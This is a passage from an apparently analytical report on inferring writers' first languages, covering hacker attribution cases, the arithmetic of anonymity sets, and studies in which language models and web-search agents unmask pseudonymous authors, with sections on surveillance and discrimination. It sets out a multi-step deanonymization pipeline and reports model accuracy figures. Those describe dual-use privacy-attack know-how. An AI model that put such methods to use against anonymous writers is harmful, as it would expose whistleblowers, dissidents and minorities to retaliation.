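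Forensic linguists have generally preferred methods they can explain. *The Application of Forensic Linguistics in Cyber Crime Investigations* reports that analysts tend not to rely on complex statistical methods for comparing authors, even those that tests show to be reliable, because such methods offer little explanation. Kredens, Perkins and Grant, in *Developing a framework for the explanation of interlingual features*, argue that an analyst who understands why a feature occurs can judge what its presence or absence means in a new context. A missing article, for example, is weaker evidence in a text message than in a formal letter, because native speakers also drop articles when they text.

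Grant (2023) argues in *The Role of Explanation in Forensic Linguistic Expert Evidence* that validation is "necessary but insufficient" and that explanation is also crucial. The case for explanation comes largely from Grant, Perkins and their colleagues at Aston University, who have developed methods of this kind, but Perkins's error is a good argument for it. She published her features, counts and weights, so other people can find the mistake and see how much depended on the word "site", which they could not do if a chatbot had only answered "Persian".

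But a clear explanation can still lead to the wrong answer. Perkins could explain every feature in her example, but this did not prevent the mistake. An expert who lists ten convincing traces of Persian has not shown how often the same traces appear in the English of Azeri or Turkish speakers. Only testing can show that, so a well-tested opaque method is a better basis for stating the strength of the evidence than an untested method with good explanations.

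Investigators looking for a lead can reasonably use the most accurate method available, after removing names and remarks about the writer's background from the text. They will check the result themselves, so an explanation is useful mainly if it helps them do that. In court, the other side must be able to challenge the evidence, so an expert should have both test results and an explanation.

Prefix scoring might make it possible to combine them. An analyst could calibrate the total score on suitable texts, then pick out the words that contributed most to it for a linguist to explain to the court.

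## Native language analysis in cybercrime cases

Between 2014 and 2017, private security companies analysed the language of messages from three major hacking cases. Their analysts compared odd phrases and errors by hand, without a trained classifier or a language model, and published their conclusions within weeks. US prosecutors later charged a suspect in two of the cases, so those conclusions can be compared with other evidence.

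### Sony Pictures, 2014

In November 2014, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace stole data from Sony Pictures and damaged thousands of its computers. In December, a message of about 100 words threatened cinemas that showed *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. It ended, "All the world will denounce the SONY." The FBI blamed North Korea but kept much of its evidence secret, and many security researchers were unconvinced.

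Linguists and other readers discussed the threat in the comments on Language Log's *Sony hacker language*. Shlomo Argamon, a computer scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, at first suggested that someone with excellent English had deliberately added errors, mostly ones consistent with Korean, but he warned that the text was short and that he didn't know Korean. Three hours later, he thought machine translation was a good explanation. He had written a Hebrew version of the threat, and Google's software translated it into English of similar quality, though Microsoft's did worse.

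Taia Global, a cybersecurity consultancy where Argamon was also chief scientist, announced a different conclusion three days later. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, his team found 20 unusual English phrases in the hackers' messages. Linguists compared these with word-for-word translations in Korean, Mandarin, Russian and German. Fifteen phrases looked like literal translations from Russian and nine from Korean, while none matched Mandarin or German. The team also checked five ungrammatical constructions and found that three would be correct in Russian and one in Korean.

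Argamon told the newspaper that Korean was still possible but much less likely than Russian. In an NPR interview published by WGBH, he cited "One beside you can be our member" as an example of a word-for-word translation from Russian. In its own summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack*, Taia said the attackers were "definitely not" Mandarin or German speakers.

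The news reports give only the totals, not how many phrases fit both Russian and Korean. Fifteen and nine add up to 24, so at least four of the 20 phrases fit both languages and couldn't help to choose between them. If exactly four did, 11 phrases fit only Russian and five fit only Korean. That would be weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 16 tosses about one time in ten. If all nine Korean phrases also fit Russian, six phrases fit only Russian and none fit only Korean, which would be stronger evidence.

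More seriously, the test probably favours Russian. Jongseong Park, a native Korean speaker who commented on Language Log, wrote that Korean word order and grammar are so different from English that Korean speakers who can write readable English have learned not to translate word for word. If so, their English should contain fewer literal translations than a Russian speaker's, even if both make as many mistakes. Park still found a literal translation in the threat, where "is called by the greed of Sony Pictures Entertainment" copies a Korean construction meaning "brought on by".

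Taia could have checked for this bias by applying its method to English texts by known Korean speakers. If Russian had also been the best match for those texts, the result for the Sony messages would have meant very little.

An article in Slate made several other objections. Taia assumed that everyone who wrote the messages had the same first language, because it had too little text to analyse them separately. But some of the messages probably didn't come from the hackers. For example, a post that seemed more likely to be theirs disowned a threatening email to Sony's staff. Taia also ignored some errors, such as "It's your false", and didn't count the places where the writers used "a" and "the" correctly.

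In *Why the Sony hack is unlikely to be the work of North Korea*, the security researcher Marc Rogers (2014) thought the text read as if an English speaker were pretending to write badly. He suspected a disgruntled Sony employee. People with relevant knowledge had therefore attributed much the same messages to Russian, Korean and English speakers.

Taia Global continued to investigate Russian involvement in the Sony attack. In *New Evidence Shows Russian Hackers Had Access To Sony's Network* (2015), the company based its claim of Russian access on contact with a hacker known as Yama Tough. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony Breach*, Taia thought that either Russians and North Koreans had attacked Sony separately at the same time or North Korea's denial was true. Even if Russian hackers got into the network, this wouldn't show that they wrote the threats.

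Other investigators found evidence that supported different conclusions. eWeek's *Doubts Persist Over North Korean Link to Sony Hack Despite NSA Claim* cites a report that intelligence from the US National Security Agency (NSA) was the key factor in blaming North Korea. In 2016, a group of security companies concluded that the hackers had government backing and weren't insiders, according to Fortune's *This Is the Closest Anyone's Gotten to Finding the Sony Hackers* (2016). The group didn't say which government.

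In 2018, US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, with taking part in the attack. The Department of Justice's announcement (2018) describes Park as a member of the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that worked for the North Korean government. The evidence it lists includes linked email accounts, shared malware code and North Korean internet addresses, but not the language of the messages.

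The charges are only accusations, but this evidence is much stronger than Taia's 20 phrases. Taia was probably wrong about the attackers, though its conclusion about the messages could still be right if the North Koreans had a Russian speaker write them. An unnamed US official suggested in 2014 that North Korea had hired outside hackers, but Schneier called this "nonsense", and none of the evidence described here points to a Russian writer.

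### The Shadow Brokers, 2016

The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016, offering stolen NSA hacking tools for sale in very broken English. Argamon concluded within days that the author was most likely a native speaker of American English who had added errors at random. He published his reasoning in Taia Global's *Initial Linguistic Analysis of the Shadowbrokers Texts* (2016). The analysis was again qualitative and assumed a single author.

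The texts often lacked articles, the "to" in phrases like "want to get", and verbs such as "should" and "will". They also had "is breaking" for "breaks" and "are go" for "go". Yet the spelling was perfect, even in words like "dictatorship" and "consolation". Argamon thought that a spelling checker would have left at least one "Cupertino", a wrong but correctly spelled word suggested by the software. The lack of Cupertinos is weak evidence, because a careful writer can choose the right suggestion each time. Argamon had noted that the Sony threat also had perfect spelling and no Cupertinos, and he later attributed the Sony messages to Russian speakers.

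Argamon also found it suspicious that the author made the same errors only a little more than half the time. He argued that real learners' errors come from deeply held intuitions about grammar, so they should be more consistent. But real learners are often inconsistent. For example, the learners of Danish whose first language lacks the verb-second rule broke that rule in only 27% of the relevant clauses. Argamon also thought it odd that someone who knew the *-ing* form would write "they are go", but a learner who has only half mastered the form might well use it in some places and not in others.

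Argamon's best evidence is the idioms. The author wrote "go bye bye", "bidding war" and "where leave Wealthy Elites", which omits "does that". Argamon reasoned that someone with weak English wouldn't know these idioms and a strong speaker wouldn't make such mistakes in them, so a native speaker had probably written the phrases correctly and then added the errors. Someone who learned English from films and online forums could know plenty of idioms and still have poor grammar, but the combination does look odd.

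Alexey Kovalev, an English–Russian translator, told Motherboard that the errors looked deliberate to him as well. His agreement is some evidence, because he presumably knows what Russian speakers' English normally looks like. But neither man compared the texts with real learners' writing or with deliberate imitations, so it's hard to say how much more typical these errors are of a fake than of a real learner.

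If the author was a non-native speaker after all, Argamon thought a Slavic first language such as Russian or Polish was much more likely than a Germanic or Romance one. He didn't consider languages from other families, although missing articles would also fit Korean or Chinese.

The authors' identity was still publicly unknown years later, so his conclusion could not be checked. Fortune (2017) referred only to the group's supposed government backers. Even a correct conclusion would not have shown whom the author worked for, because a native English speaker could have been a disgruntled American insider or an employee of a foreign government.

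### WannaCry, 2017

In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, locking victims' files and demanding payment to release them. The security company Flashpoint compared all 28 versions of its ransom note. Language Log's *Attribution of the WannaCry ransomware to Chinese speakers* (2017) quotes much of Flashpoint's report.

Flashpoint found that a person had probably written only three of the 28 notes: the English one and the two Chinese ones, in simplified and traditional characters. The other 25 matched Google Translate's versions of the English note by at least 96%, according to SecurityWeek's *Linguistic Analysis Suggests WannaCry Authors Speak Chinese*, so they were useless as independent evidence about the writer.

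The English note was mostly good but included the sentence "But you have not so enough time." Flashpoint concluded that its author probably wasn't a native speaker. This was the only part of the analysis that resembled native language identification, and it didn't establish the writer's first language.

The evidence for Chinese came from the Chinese notes, which were longer than the others and included content missing from them. They also contained a typing error. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and letting software convert it to characters. The Chinese for "help" is *bangzhu*, but the writer had apparently typed *bangzu*, and the software produced a different second character. A translation program is unlikely to make this mistake, so a person had probably typed the text.

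The blog's author, Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, pointed out that many southern Chinese speakers pronounce *zh* as *z*. The note also used *libai* for "week", which Flashpoint considered more common in southern China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. Several readers disagreed about this word, including one from Beijing who said it all the time but wouldn't normally write it. Mair thought the writer was less likely to be from Taiwan than from the other places, because people there usually type with a different system and have another word for "software".

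Flashpoint had high confidence that the writer was fluent in Chinese, but was less sure that Chinese was their first language. There are some signs that it wasn't. Jonathan Smith, another contributor to the discussion, noticed an odd expression for paying a fee and an arguably ungrammatical sentence. A native speaker could have made these mistakes in a hurry, but so could a Korean who had learned Chinese well.

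The Korean note was full of basic errors, and one expert told Fortune that it wasn't the work of a native speaker. The errors are weak evidence about the attackers if the note came from Google Translate. Researchers at ElevenPaths, part of the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica, found better evidence in the files that contained the notes. According to Threatpost's *Metadata Analysis Draws Its Own Conclusions on WannaCry Authors*, the author's copy of Microsoft Word had Korean as its default language. From the file times, the team also estimated that the author was probably in UTC+9, the time zone that includes Korea.

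Sergio de los Santos, who led the research, thought that a Korean speaker had written bad Korean on purpose. It is also possible that the attackers didn't bother to correct Google's translation.

In its criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, the US Department of Justice also accuses the Lazarus Group of creating WannaCry. It describes code that WannaCry shared with the group's earlier malware. A program that spread an early version of WannaCry received commands through the same Saudi Arabian internet address as malware from a family that the hackers had used against Sony. Someone using a North Korean address repeatedly visited a blog about the software flaw that WannaCry exploited, including on the day the attack began.

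The ransom note files listed "Messi" as their author. The suspects had also used the footballer Lionel Messi's name for an email address connected to an account created from North Korea. Many people might choose the same name, so this clue is useful only alongside the others.

Flashpoint's conclusion is compatible with the charges because Flashpoint identified a language the note's writer knew, while prosecutors accused a group of creating the malware. Jon Condra, one of Flashpoint's analysts, made this distinction in CIO Africa's *Why linguistics can't always identify cyber attackers' nationality* (2017), and Flashpoint warned in its report that its findings were "not enough to determine the nationality of the author(s)". The writer could have been a Chinese speaker hired by the group, or a North Korean who had learned Chinese. The company that allegedly employed Park had offices in China.

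The second explanation fits the regional clues less well than the other details. CIO Africa reports that North Korean hackers often operate from northeastern China, but Flashpoint and Mair thought the note's Chinese was southern. Either the regional clues were unreliable, as some of Mair's readers suspected, or the writer had learned Chinese elsewhere.

### Common weaknesses

The Sony messages contained fewer than 2,000 words in total. Inferring a first language needs much less text than identifying an individual author, so The New York Times was too harsh in comparing this total with the 6,500 words per suspect that one author-identification program requires. When GPT-4 inferred first languages from exam essays, its accuracy stopped improving at around 240 words. But Taia based its main finding on 20 phrases, so judging a few of them differently could change the result.

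Taia's list of four languages also left out many plausible ones. Several commenters on Language Log thought the errors in the Sony threat were typical of Korean speakers, but also of Japanese or Indian speakers. Ukrainian or Polish might have matched the phrases as well as Russian did.

A single writer's English can also show traces of more than one language. Argamon told CIO Africa that if a Mandarin speaker learns Russian and then writes in English, the English will show more features of Russian than of Mandarin. Taia's result for Sony could in principle reflect a language that the writer learned at work. If several people wrote a text, an analyst may mistake a mixture of their habits for the influence of one person's first language.

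None of the three analyses had a known error rate. Even now, TOEFL11, the usual benchmark, couldn't provide one for the main comparison in the Sony case, because it has essays by Korean speakers but none by Russian speakers.

The possibility of deception makes a wrong conclusion difficult to disprove. If the errors match Korean, the writer might be Korean or might be imitating a Korean writer. If they don't match, the North Koreans might have hired someone else. These explanations are reasonable, but an analysis that fits every outcome can't help an investigator choose between them. According to CIO Africa, longer texts reduce this problem because it's hard to fake the same kinds of error consistently. To detect faking this way, an analyst would need to know how consistent genuine learners' errors are.

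Argamon had more success with Guccifer 2.0, the name used to release documents stolen from the US Democratic Party in 2016. Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be Romanian but kept leaving out articles in an interview. Argamon took this as strong evidence that the writer's native language was Russian, because Romanian has articles and Russian doesn't. In 2018, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with running the account.

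In this case, the analyst had a specific claim to test, and the two languages differed clearly on a common feature. The missing articles were good evidence against the claim, but they couldn't by themselves distinguish Russian from the many other languages without articles. Other evidence also led to suspicion of Russia.

In 2017, Argamon told CIO Africa that "no one should be using linguistics solely for attribution." News reports and headlines were often less careful than the analysts. Threatpost reported that Flashpoint had found a native Chinese or English speaker, although Flashpoint thought the writer of the English text was probably not a native speaker. Taia was partly responsible for the exaggeration of its own findings, since it promised in the title of its Sony report to establish the attackers' nationality.

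### Who funds and uses the research

Cybersecurity companies are still interested in these methods. The 2025 experiments with false names and stereotypes came from a joint project of the University of Zurich and PRODAFT, a threat-intelligence company. Such companies study hacking groups and sell or share what they learn. Innosuisse, the Swiss government's innovation agency, supported the project.

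Those experiments are relevant to criminal investigations, where a false signature is much more likely than in an English exam. But Uluslu and colleagues describe their system as a research tool and say they don't intend it for critical real-world applications. They also note that real cases may provide only a few sentences per author. PRODAFT's involvement shows that a company in this field sees potential in the research, but it isn't evidence that the company uses the system to identify criminals.

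The team has published its code, so a police force or another company could try the method without telling anyone. Public cases therefore don't fully show how often investigators use it, and they leave out any failed leads that investigators dropped.

Condra considers ransomware a good subject for native language analysis because the attackers have to write something their victims can understand. Phishing emails are usually less suitable because the senders copy the style of a bank or an employer to make the emails look genuine.

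Investigators who can read criminals' private chats may not need to infer the writer's first language. A chat in Spanish can narrow down the writer's origins further than mistakes in English can. Leroy Terrelonge, then a research director at Flashpoint, gave the example of *grifo*, which means "petrol station" almost only in Peru. Native language identification is most useful when the only available text is English that the offender wrote for victims or the public.

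### When offenders write with AI

The WannaCry notes already showed that translation software can remove evidence about a writer. The 25 translated notes revealed which text the attackers had translated, but hardly anything about the person who ran the software. Flashpoint could still learn something from the contrast between the fluent Chinese notes and the clumsy translations. With a current AI model, the attackers could have produced fluent notes in all 28 versions, so the Chinese ones would not have stood out.

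Older translation software also made mistakes that revealed the original language. An email from one of the Sony hackers' addresses contained a strange Korean phrase that combined "glorious Kim Jong-un" with the word for hailstones. Park recognised it as a machine translation of something like "All hail the glorious Kim Jong-un", which suggests that the phrase was originally in English. A modern language model would be unlikely to confuse the two meanings of "hail", so investigators can expect fewer such clues.

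The evidence of an offender's first language that remains in a message depends on how they use AI. If they write in English and ask only for corrections, an analyst may still be able to infer their first language, but a full paraphrase removes most of the evidence. If they give instructions in Russian and the AI model writes the English message, it may contain none of their own wording. If an AI agent handles a ransom negotiation by itself, the messages may have no human writer.

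A native language identification system would still give an answer in all these cases, so analysts should first check for signs of AI writing. If investigators can recover the offender's instructions to the AI model, those would be better evidence than the finished message and may well be in the offender's first language.

AI editing doesn't remove the technical traces around a message. In the Sony case, a text file contained four characters that looked like nonsense under most settings. A reader of Language Log found that under Chinese or Korean settings they displayed as double angle brackets, which North Korean texts use as quotation marks. The Korean setting in the WannaCry author's copy of Word is a similar clue. Offenders can fake these traces too. Sceptics pointed out that this was possible for the Korean settings on the computers used to build the Sony malware. But investigators can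 compare the traces with account records and internet addresses, which are harder to fake consistently than a few mistakes in English.

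## From a first language to a named person

A first language hardly ever identifies a writer by itself, but an investigator can combine it with other facts until very few people fit them all. The anonymity set is the group of people who could still be the author, given the facts known so far. Suppose someone posts anonymously on a forum with 100,000 users, 2% of whom share the author's first language. Correctly inferring that language reduces the anonymity set to 2,000 people.

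### Adding up the evidence

Privacy researchers measure such reductions in bits, where one bit halves the set. If a share $p$ of the users have a trait, learning that the author has it provides

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of information. A first language shared by 2% of users provides 5.6 bits. Singling out one person among 100,000 takes $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits, so the language provides about a third of the total.

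The bits from unrelated traits add up. If the author is also a nurse, as 5% of users are, that adds 4.3 bits and leaves 100 people. If the author also keeps bees, as 2% of users do, that adds another 5.6 bits and leaves two people. None of these facts is very unusual, and the author may have mentioned the last two in passing.

Related traits add less, because the first one already makes the second more likely. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of someone born in December who turns out to be a Capricorn. A star sign alone would provide about 3.6 bits, but after the month of birth it adds only 1.63. For two traits $A$ and $B$, the total is

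$$I(A,B) = -\log_2 p(A) - \log_2 p(B \mid A)$$

where $p(B \mid A)$ is the share of people with trait $A$ who also have trait $B$.

First language and country of residence overlap only partly. Suppose the forum has 2,000 native Turkish speakers, 1,500 of whom live in Turkey, and 1,600 users in Turkey in total. Another 3,000 users live in Norway, and ten of them are native Turkish speakers.

| What the investigator knows | People left | Bits so far |
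|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 0 |
| The author's first language is Turkish | 2,000 | 5.6 |
| The author also lives in Turkey | 1,500 | 6.1 |
| The author lives in Norway instead | 10 | 13.3 |

Living in Turkey would provide 6.0 bits alone, but it adds only 0.4 once the investigator knows the language. An investigator who treated the two facts as unrelated would expect 32 people to remain instead of 1,500. Living in Norway provides 5.1 bits alone but 7.6 once the language is known. An inferred first language therefore exposes emigrants much more than people who live where most others share their language.

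### When the inferred language is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that every inference is right. If an investigator keeps only the Turkish speakers on the list but the author is an Azeri speaker, anyone later picked from it will be the wrong person. The risk grows with each inferred trait. If three inferences are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the author stays on the list only 73% of the time.

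The investigator also rarely knows every forum user's first language and may have to infer it from their posts. A system that detects 90% of Turkish speakers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would leave 3,760 accounts. This would narrow the search by 4.7 bits instead of 5.6, and the system would have a 10% chance of missing a Turkish-speaking author.

It is safer to keep everyone on the list and use the inferred language only to change their ranking. Turkish speakers then move up, but strong evidence of another kind can still bring the Azeri speaker to the top.

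### First language as a feature in attribution

*Native Language Identification Improves Authorship Attribution* (Uluslu, Schneider and Yildizli, 2024) tested an approach of this kind. Yildizli works at PRODAFT, which also took part in the 2025 experiments with false names. The team collected 1,000 documents by 50 Reddit users, ten native speakers each of Dutch, French, German, Russian and Turkish. Each document combined enough posts about politics to reach at least 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

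The attribution system used two classifiers, one based on words and the other on letter sequences, to estimate how likely each candidate was to have written a document. Llama 3 70B separately predicted the writer's first language, without any training for the task. A final classifier learned how much weight to give each of these outputs. The team tested the system with between 5 and 50 candidates and repeated the test 20 times for each number of candidates.

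| Candidates | Accuracy without first language | Accuracy with first language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 66% |
| 10 | 46% | 55% |
| 25 | 27% | 42% |
| 50 | 17% | 27% |

Averaged over all ten group sizes, accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. The improvement was statistically significant for every size except five candidates.

These gains are surprisingly large given that Llama wasn't very good at identifying the languages. Its F1 score was 54 out of 100 with this prompt, and 47 after software removed place names and nationalities. Even a perfect label would provide only 2.3 bits here, since it would reduce 50 candidates to ten.

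One possible explanation is that a wrong label can still be useful if it is consistent. If Llama answered "German" for most of one Dutch speaker's documents, the final classifier could learn to treat "German" as a sign of that author. The labels may also partly reflect what people wrote about. When the team changed "the Gezi protests" to "the Moscow protests" in one text, the model's answer changed from Turkish to Russian. In the study, the model's answer helped with attribution, but traces of the first language may not account for all of the improvement.

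*(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2025), the only later work that seems to connect native language and attribution directly, suggests that native language plays a smaller role. It studied 411 Reddit users who stated their native language, including 250 non-native English speakers, most of them highly proficient. A classifier trained on about 5,000 words of each suspect's older comments then tried to attribute newer ones.

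With 16 non-native suspects, accuracy was about 69% when their native languages varied and 67% when they all had the same one. If first-language traces did much to distinguish these writers, the task should have been considerably harder when they all shared a language. The baseline in the 2024 study was much weaker, at 37% with 15 candidates, so an extra clue could have improved accuracy more. The two studies used different texts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

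Wyss and Overdorf also removed the true author from the list of suspects, so the classifier had to pick someone else. In tests of native language, gender and age, it tended to pick someone who shared that trait with the true author, even when the text was in the author's usual style. An investigator who leaves the true author off the list is therefore likely to suspect someone with a similar background. When the true author was on the list, native language had no effect on how often the classifier was wrong.

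### One text and no suspects

Desai and colleagues showed each frontier model a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of suspects, and no samples of anyone's writing to compare with the text.

Their largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and the names of the 3,342 reviewers had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. One member of the team had helped run the conference and did all the tests on these reviews himself. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, was right for 5.4%.

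The models could do this because they had learned about many of the reviewers from other writing. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate how familiar it was with that person. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown.

The same pattern appeared on Reddit. The team collected 1,258 recent comments of at least 200 words and asked Fable 5.2 for the username behind each one. It was right for 31% of them overall, but its accuracy depended heavily on how much the user had written in the same forum during an earlier 12-month period.

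| Posts and comments in the forum | Fable 5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

A username isn't a legal name, so correctly attributing a comment links it to an account and not necessarily to a person. That link can still do a lot of harm if the account's other posts reveal who the user is.

More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 mainly on Reddit accounts that it rated as a little familiar, where its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On accounts it rated as very familiar, its accuracy was about 90% at both settings.

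The models' confidence scores help someone who wants to unmask a writer judge which answers to trust. On the public texts, which also included stories, scientific papers and journal reviews, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. The models rarely refused when the team used the programming interface, but Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Paraphrasing the texts lowered accuracy but did not make the writers safe from identification.

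A text's subject explains only part of the models' success. Opus 5.5 identified a paper's reviewer 2% of the time with only the paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time with the full text of the review. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

First-language traces sometimes appear in the models' explanations. One example is the scientist whose review had "faintly non-native syntax". According to Fable 5.2's explanation, a specialist point about economic growth and wellbeing narrowed the candidates to a few people, and the spelling and phrasing then ruled out most of those. If the explanation is accurate, the first-language traces supplied the last small part of the information used to identify the scientist.

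However, the explanations for correct answers about the ICML reviews tended to cite technical reasoning and earlier research. Nobody has measured how many of these identifications would fail if the texts contained no traces of the writer's first language.

### Combining clues with web search

A model that doesn't recognise someone's writing can still look for a person who matches the facts in it. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, did this with interviews that Anthropic had published without names. Li had a model with web search look for published papers that matched the projects scientists described. The method identified six of 24 scientists.

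*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. The researchers chose users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and used a language model to summarise their posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web for each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

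The team also built a cheaper method that can search a large set of accounts. Starting from a LinkedIn profile, it looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

1. A language model summarises what each person has revealed about themselves.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the profile.
3. One model picks the best match or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice.
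4. The method keeps only matches above a chosen level of confidence.

This method identified 45.1% of 987 people when the team set the threshold so that 99% of the matches were right. An older method based on fixed categories, such as employer and city, identified 0.1%.

Again, people who share more information are much easier to match. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision (nine out of ten matches were right), they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

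These figures probably overstate the risk to careful users. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles they edited are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

In *AgentDoxx*, a test at Northeastern University, Wen and Li (2026) used 822 simulated interviews because the right answers for real interviews are usually unknown. Each was based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. The interviews implied identifying details instead of stating them, and reviewers removed names. With web search, the five best systems identified 47–48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without searching.

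GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote every answer in these interviews, so the answers contained no traces of how the real people write. The systems identified almost half of these people from facts about their lives and work alone. Identifying people with this much information online doesn't require inferring their first language from mistakes in their English.

Removing more names offered limited protection. Wen and Li masked the remaining named entities, such as organisations and places, in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one system had identified. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing facts with plausible false ones worked better, lowering average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. However, several reasoning models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept the candidate who matched everything else. These models evidently didn't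 rule out a candidate over a single mismatch, so one wrong trait would not always protect the author.

The wrong answers could also hurt people. When the right name appeared in the search results but the system didn't choose it, the system named another person 81.6% of the time.

### What a first language still adds

Inferring a writer's first language from a text adds no information beyond what the text already contains. The inference can still help a simple classifier that counts words and letters, as in the 2024 study, because the language model that makes it has knowledge the classifier lacks. A frontier model that reads the whole text can use the same traces of the first language without naming the language first, so a separate inference helps only if the model would otherwise have missed them.

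A list of possible authors, by contrast, adds new information. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had chosen not to appear on the list. Reliable records of suspects' first languages could help similarly, though no one seems to have tested this.

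The results from Hacker News allow a rough estimate of how much a first-language filter might help. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, a loss of about two percentage points each time the number of candidates doubled. A perfect filter that kept 2% of the candidates should therefore raise the larger search's success rate by about 11 points, to roughly 67%.

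An imperfect filter would also discard some of the right people. To find more people than a search without it, the filter would have to keep the right person more than about 83% of the time. Nicholls and Alperin's fine-tuned model identified the first language of Reddit users with 78.7% accuracy, choosing from only six languages. A system like that, used as a strict filter, might find slightly fewer people than a search without one. Even the estimate for a perfect filter may be too high, because people with the same first language probably resemble one another more than random candidates do.

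A first-language inference adds little for writers who have published a lot under a known name or username, because a frontier model may recognise them directly and their subject usually narrows down who they are more than their grammar does. The inference may still be useful as a check. If a model names a native English speaker but the text has strong traces of Russian, an investigator has a reason to doubt the answer.

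When a writer has a public career but has written little online, a model can search for someone who matches the facts they mention, even though it can't recognise their writing. Knowing the writer's first language might suggest which country's websites to search or help to choose between two candidates, but none of these studies measured that benefit.

Writers with almost no public text or biography are the hardest to name. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment. For users the model didn't know at all, it was right all five times on only 0.4% of the comments. Native language identification still works on these writers because it relies on what a model has learned about other speakers of the same language. It is therefore one of the few methods that reveal anything about a person who has left no other trace. But on a forum of 100,000 people, it leaves about 2,000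 possible authors.

The risk is much greater in a small group. Suppose an employee with no public writing sends an anonymous complaint to their employer, which has 200 staff, four of whom are native Polish speakers. Correctly inferring Polish provides the same 5.6 bits as before, but leaves only four people. The employer probably has emails from all of them and can compare their writing with the complaint. If someone outside the company had written it instead, the comparison might still produce a plausible match, and one of the four could be blamed.

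## Surveillance, discrimination and the law

An employer who narrows the possible writers of an anonymous complaint to four Polish-speaking employees can harm all four. The writer may lose their job because the inference was right, and the other three may come under suspicion for a complaint they didn't write.

There seems to be no public case in which someone suffered serious harm because software inferred their first language from their English. The documented harms come from related practices, such as language analysis by human experts and attempts to unmask anonymous critics by other means. NLI could plausibly make some of these harms easier to inflict.

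### Who could be harmed

The governments of Iran, Russia and China, among others, have harassed, abducted or killed critics living abroad. Many such critics write in English under false names. If Iranian officials inferred that an account's owner was a native Persian speaker, they still wouldn't know who the owner was, but they could conclude that the account probably belonged to an emigrant and was worth investigating further. This use of NLI is plausible but undocumented.

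Employers have also tried to unmask whistleblowers. In 2018, UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior employee. An employer could now use a chatbot to check such a letter's English for traces of another language in a minute, though there is no sign that Barclays looked for them.

Job applicants could also face discrimination based on their inferred native language. Field experiments in several countries have found that employers respond less often to applicants with foreign-sounding names, and some organisations remove names from applications for this reason. A cover letter could still reveal the applicant's first language. Correcting its grammar would not reliably prevent this, since GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying native languages hardly fell after minimal edits.

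Innocent people can come under suspicion just because they share a language with an offender. In Kniffka's case of threatening letters at a German company, police watched two employees but caught only one writing a letter. The surveillance of the other employee is a documented but limited harm.

*Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) proposes that a fair system should not place anyone near the top of a list of possible authors significantly more often than chance for texts they didn't write. If an employer with 200 staff draws up lists of four suspects, each innocent person would appear on 2% of the lists by chance. A model that defaults to "Spanish" when the evidence is weak could put the company's few Spanish speakers on far more.

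### First language as a stand-in for ethnic origin

Someone who wants to discriminate by ethnic or national origin can use first language as a proxy, though how well this works depends on the language. Most native speakers of Kurdish or Tibetan belong to the corresponding ethnic group, while Spanish and Arabic are the first languages of people from many countries and ethnic groups.

An accurate inference can expose something a writer has good reason to hide, such as a Kurdish background in a place where Kurds face hostility. It can also lead to a false conclusion about nationality. Many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian, so an employer or landlord could treat a Ukrainian refugee as a Russian citizen even when a model has correctly identified the refugee's first language.

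Mistaken inferences expose people to hostility meant for another group. These mistakes may be especially common for minorities, because the usual test datasets leave out many languages. TOEFL11, for example, has no essays by Kurdish, Uyghur or Tibetan speakers. A system limited to its 11 languages might label a Kurdish speaker as Turkish and a Uyghur speaker as Chinese. Such an error could protect a writer in hiding, but it could undermine an asylum seeker whose claim depends on belonging to the minority.

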